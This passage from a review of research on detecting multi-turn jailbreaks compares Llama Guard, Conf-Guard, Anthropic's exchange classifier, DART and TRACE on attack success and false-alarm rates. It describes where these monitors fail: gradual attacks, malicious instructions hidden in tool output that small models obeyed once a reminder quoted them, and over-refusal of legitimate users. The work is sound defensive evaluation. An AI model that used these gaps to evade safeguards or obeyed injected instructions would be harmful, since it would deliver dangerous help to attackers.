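Giving Llama Guard the conversation history slightly improved its results against human attacks but made them much worse against automated ones. Results also got worse in three further tests, where the researchers had told the tested model to be more compliant. This version of Llama Guard is very small, and several pages of harmless text may cause it to miss one harmful answer. Developers can't assume that a filter will detect gradual attacks just because they give it the whole conversation.

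Conf-Guard's main contribution is a way to choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee. The developer collects *n* attack conversations, marks where the harm first appears in each, and picks γ, the share of attacks to stop in time. The threshold must stop at least a share (*n* + 1)γ / *n* of the collected attacks before the harm appears. With 60 conversations and a goal of 90%, that share is 61 × 0.9 / 60 = 91.5%, or 55 of the 60.

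The guarantee holds on average if future attacks come from the same mixture as the collected ones. Attackers keep inventing new methods, and when Zhang and colleagues tested strategies missing from the collection, the guaranteed rate held in most cases but not all. The guarantee doesn't cover harmless conversations, so a system that stopped every conversation at the first message would satisfy it.

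### A classifier for the whole exchange

Anthropic has built an "exchange classifier" that judges a model's answer together with the conversation that led to it, while the model is still writing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the company's earlier system, which used separate classifiers for questions and answers, could miss harmful answers that looked harmless without the question.

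This took more compute, so the researchers added a lighter first stage. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the protected model's internal numbers, scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate language model for a closer check. The final decision combines the scores from both stages.

The researchers paid people to try to get each version to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of the eight.

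| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is clear, but the differences in security are less certain. If the exchange classifier were no better than the earlier system, testers would still have found two or fewer vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. Nobody in the bounty programme found a method that got either of the last two systems to answer all eight questions in detail. Expert testers outside the programme did find one for the two-classifier system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

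This test also differs from ActorBreaker's because it requires one strategy that works on most of a set of questions, whereas ActorBreaker writes a new conversation for every target. An attack that extracted only one dangerous answer wouldn't count as high-risk here, although one answer might be all a malicious user wants. The classifiers cover only weapons of mass destruction, so they leave out most of HarmBench's categories, such as harassment and misinformation.

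### Detecting risk inside the model

Other researchers use a model's internal representations to follow a whole conversation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, introduced a method called DART. It compares the model's representation before and after each new message, and measures how far the change points in a direction that they have learned to associate with harm. If *h*₀ is the representation at the start, *h*ₜ₊₁ the one after message *t*, and *u* the harmful direction, the running total is

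*A*ₜ = (*h*ₜ₊₁ − *h*₀) · *u*.

Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.8 and three messages contribute 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. None would set off the alarm alone, but their total of 0.9 does. Small contributions from ordinary messages also add up, and can hide an attack or cause a false alarm. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust the direction to exclude the ways harmless conversations usually change. On one test set, with a few harmful instructions hidden in long harmless tasks, this raised the share of attacks detected from 7–40% to 60–85%, depending on the model.

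On another set, where every message advances the attack, DART detected all the attacks on six models. A quarter of them still succeeded. When the alarm goes off, DART only adds a reminder to the conversation that names the suspicious step and tells the model not to help, and some models carried on regardless. The average success rate fell from 84% to 25%. (A success here is any final answer that isn't a refusal, so the real harm was probably lower in both cases.)

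The reminder sometimes made attacks more likely to succeed. In a test of malicious instructions hidden in the output of software tools, it raised the attack success rate on the small model Qwen3-8B from 33% to 87%. The reminder quotes the malicious instruction, and small models tended to follow the quoted text.

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, apply a similar idea to each word as the model writes it. They sort the model's internal activity into 800 recurring patterns, called concepts, and record how often each appears in harmful and safe answers. A detector uses these concepts to estimate a small risk *q* for every token (a word or part of a word), and combines the estimates:

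*R*ₜ = 1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂) … (1 − *q*ₜ)

This total can only rise. If every token of a harmless answer had a risk of 0.001, the total would pass the 0.5 threshold after about 700 tokens. This may partly explain why long answers caused most of the false alarms on one of the two test sets. Overall, the detector flagged between 2.7% and 8.1% of safe answers while the model was writing them.

TRACE can also change the answer as the model writes it, by moving harmful patterns towards nearby harmless ones. Garg and colleagues compared this with three other ways of intervening. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on one test set:

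| Intervention | Attack success rate | Refusals where the original answer was safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 24.8% |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 28.9% | 32.6% |
| Pushing every answer towards refusal | 0.0% | 96.5% |
| Pushing towards refusal only for suspicious prompts | 27.8% | 49.0% |
| TRACE | 30.6% | 25.4% |

The defence in the third row stops the most attacks but makes the model almost useless. TRACE stopped about as many attacks as the reminder and caused hardly any new refusals. It did less well on Llama 3.1 8B, where 59.2% of attacks on the same test set still succeeded. These tests score individual answers, so they don't show whether TRACE would detect a series of answers that are harmful only in combination.

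### A harmless test set made from attacks

Wang and colleagues also tested DART on ActorBreaker's conversations, using a version without the adjustment for harmless changes. It detected an average of 84% of the successful attacks across six models, but only 14% on one of them. The attacks' success rate fell from 95% to 54%. They report false alarms on 11% of harmless conversations.

Those supposedly harmless conversations are the user messages from Ren and colleagues' 1,680 training conversations. Wang and colleagues wrongly describe them as sharing an actor and a topic with the attacks "but not an intent". Ren and colleagues made the conversations by attacking a model with 600 harmful instructions, so the user messages are the attacker's side. Only the refusals added at the end are safe, and those were removed along with the model's other answers.

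Many of those alarms may therefore be correct, so the 11% is not a false-alarm rate. DART also left most of these conversations alone. The paper counts this as good behaviour, but they could equally be missed attacks. The detector may have learned to tell complete attacks from shortened ones, or one attacker model's style from another's.

It is doubtful that the pairs even share a topic. The 600 attacks in the comparison probably come from Ren and colleagues' HarmBench test, since three conversations for each of 200 targets would make 600. But the training instructions were filtered to avoid those targets.

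The mistake doesn't affect DART's two main test sets, which have separate harmless conversations. But it removes what looked like the only measurement of how a detector responds to innocent people who ask about the same actors.

### Historians, students and journalists

A historian writing about a poisoning case, a student with an essay on a banned book and a journalist investigating an arms dealer all ask the kinds of questions that a concept map suggests. In the first few messages, their wording may be identical to an attacker's. In that case, a filter that blocks the attacker's questions also blocks theirs.

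None of these studies reports a false-alarm rate for such users. The available rates come from other kinds of harmless text and measure different things.

| Defence | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and circuit breakers (Ren and colleagues) | Nothing reported | – |
| Conf-Guard | Harmless conversations stopped | 5%, chosen for the comparison |
| Anthropic's probe and classifier | Exchanges flagged in normal use | 0.05% |
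| DART, with every message advancing the attack | Harmless conversations flagged | 12% on average, from 0% to 28% |
| TRACE, detection | Safe answers flagged | 2.7% to 8.1% |
| TRACE, intervention | Change in refusals where the original answer was safe | −0.2 to +1.2 points |

Even a rate of 5% is far too high for a public chatbot. Suppose 100 of every million conversations are attacks. A filter that stops 80 of the attacks and 5% of everything else would also stop about 50,000 harmless conversations, or 625 for each attack. At 0.05% it would stop about 500. (Anthropic's figure is per exchange, so the rate for a conversation with five exchanges could be up to 0.25%.)

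Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05% is by far the lowest in the table. It was measured over a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on January 1, 2026. The company's earlier paper had reported 0.38%. But an average over all traffic can hide a much higher rate for a small group. Most Claude users never mention chemistry or biology. If 1% of exchanges concerned subjects close to the forbidden ones, and all the refusals fell on those exchanges, the rate for the people asking would be 5%. There is some reason to worry about this, because when Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe by itself, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

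A detector can also react to something that merely accompanies harm. When Wang and colleagues put harmless instructions in the same format as malicious ones, DART's learned direction flagged 98% of them. Conf-Guard's measure of unusualness could have a similar problem, because specialists ask unusual questions. With concept maps, a detector could learn to treat a notorious name as a sign of bad intent.

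Defences that judge the answer are the most promising for these users. A historian usually wants to know who did something, why, and what happened afterwards, and a model can explain all of that without giving instructions. Ren and colleagues' training data follows the same principle by placing refusals only where the harm begins. But every conversation about an actor in that data ends in a refusal, and the ordinary conversations mixed in aren't about the same actors, so the model could learn to refuse in any long discussion of a notorious person.

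The obvious remedy is to collect conversations about the same actors, written by people with ordinary aims. Wang and colleagues thought they had such a set. For the novel, a publisher could ask booksellers, typesetters and book reviewers to question the model about their own work, and count how often it refuses. Developers could train on some of these conversations and keep the rest for testing.

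Such a test would have to be large to confirm a low rate. If a detector raises no false alarms in *n* independent conversations, its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Two hundred conversations without a false alarm would show only that the rate is below about 1.5%. Confirming a rate below 0.05% would take about 6,000 conversations without a false alarm.
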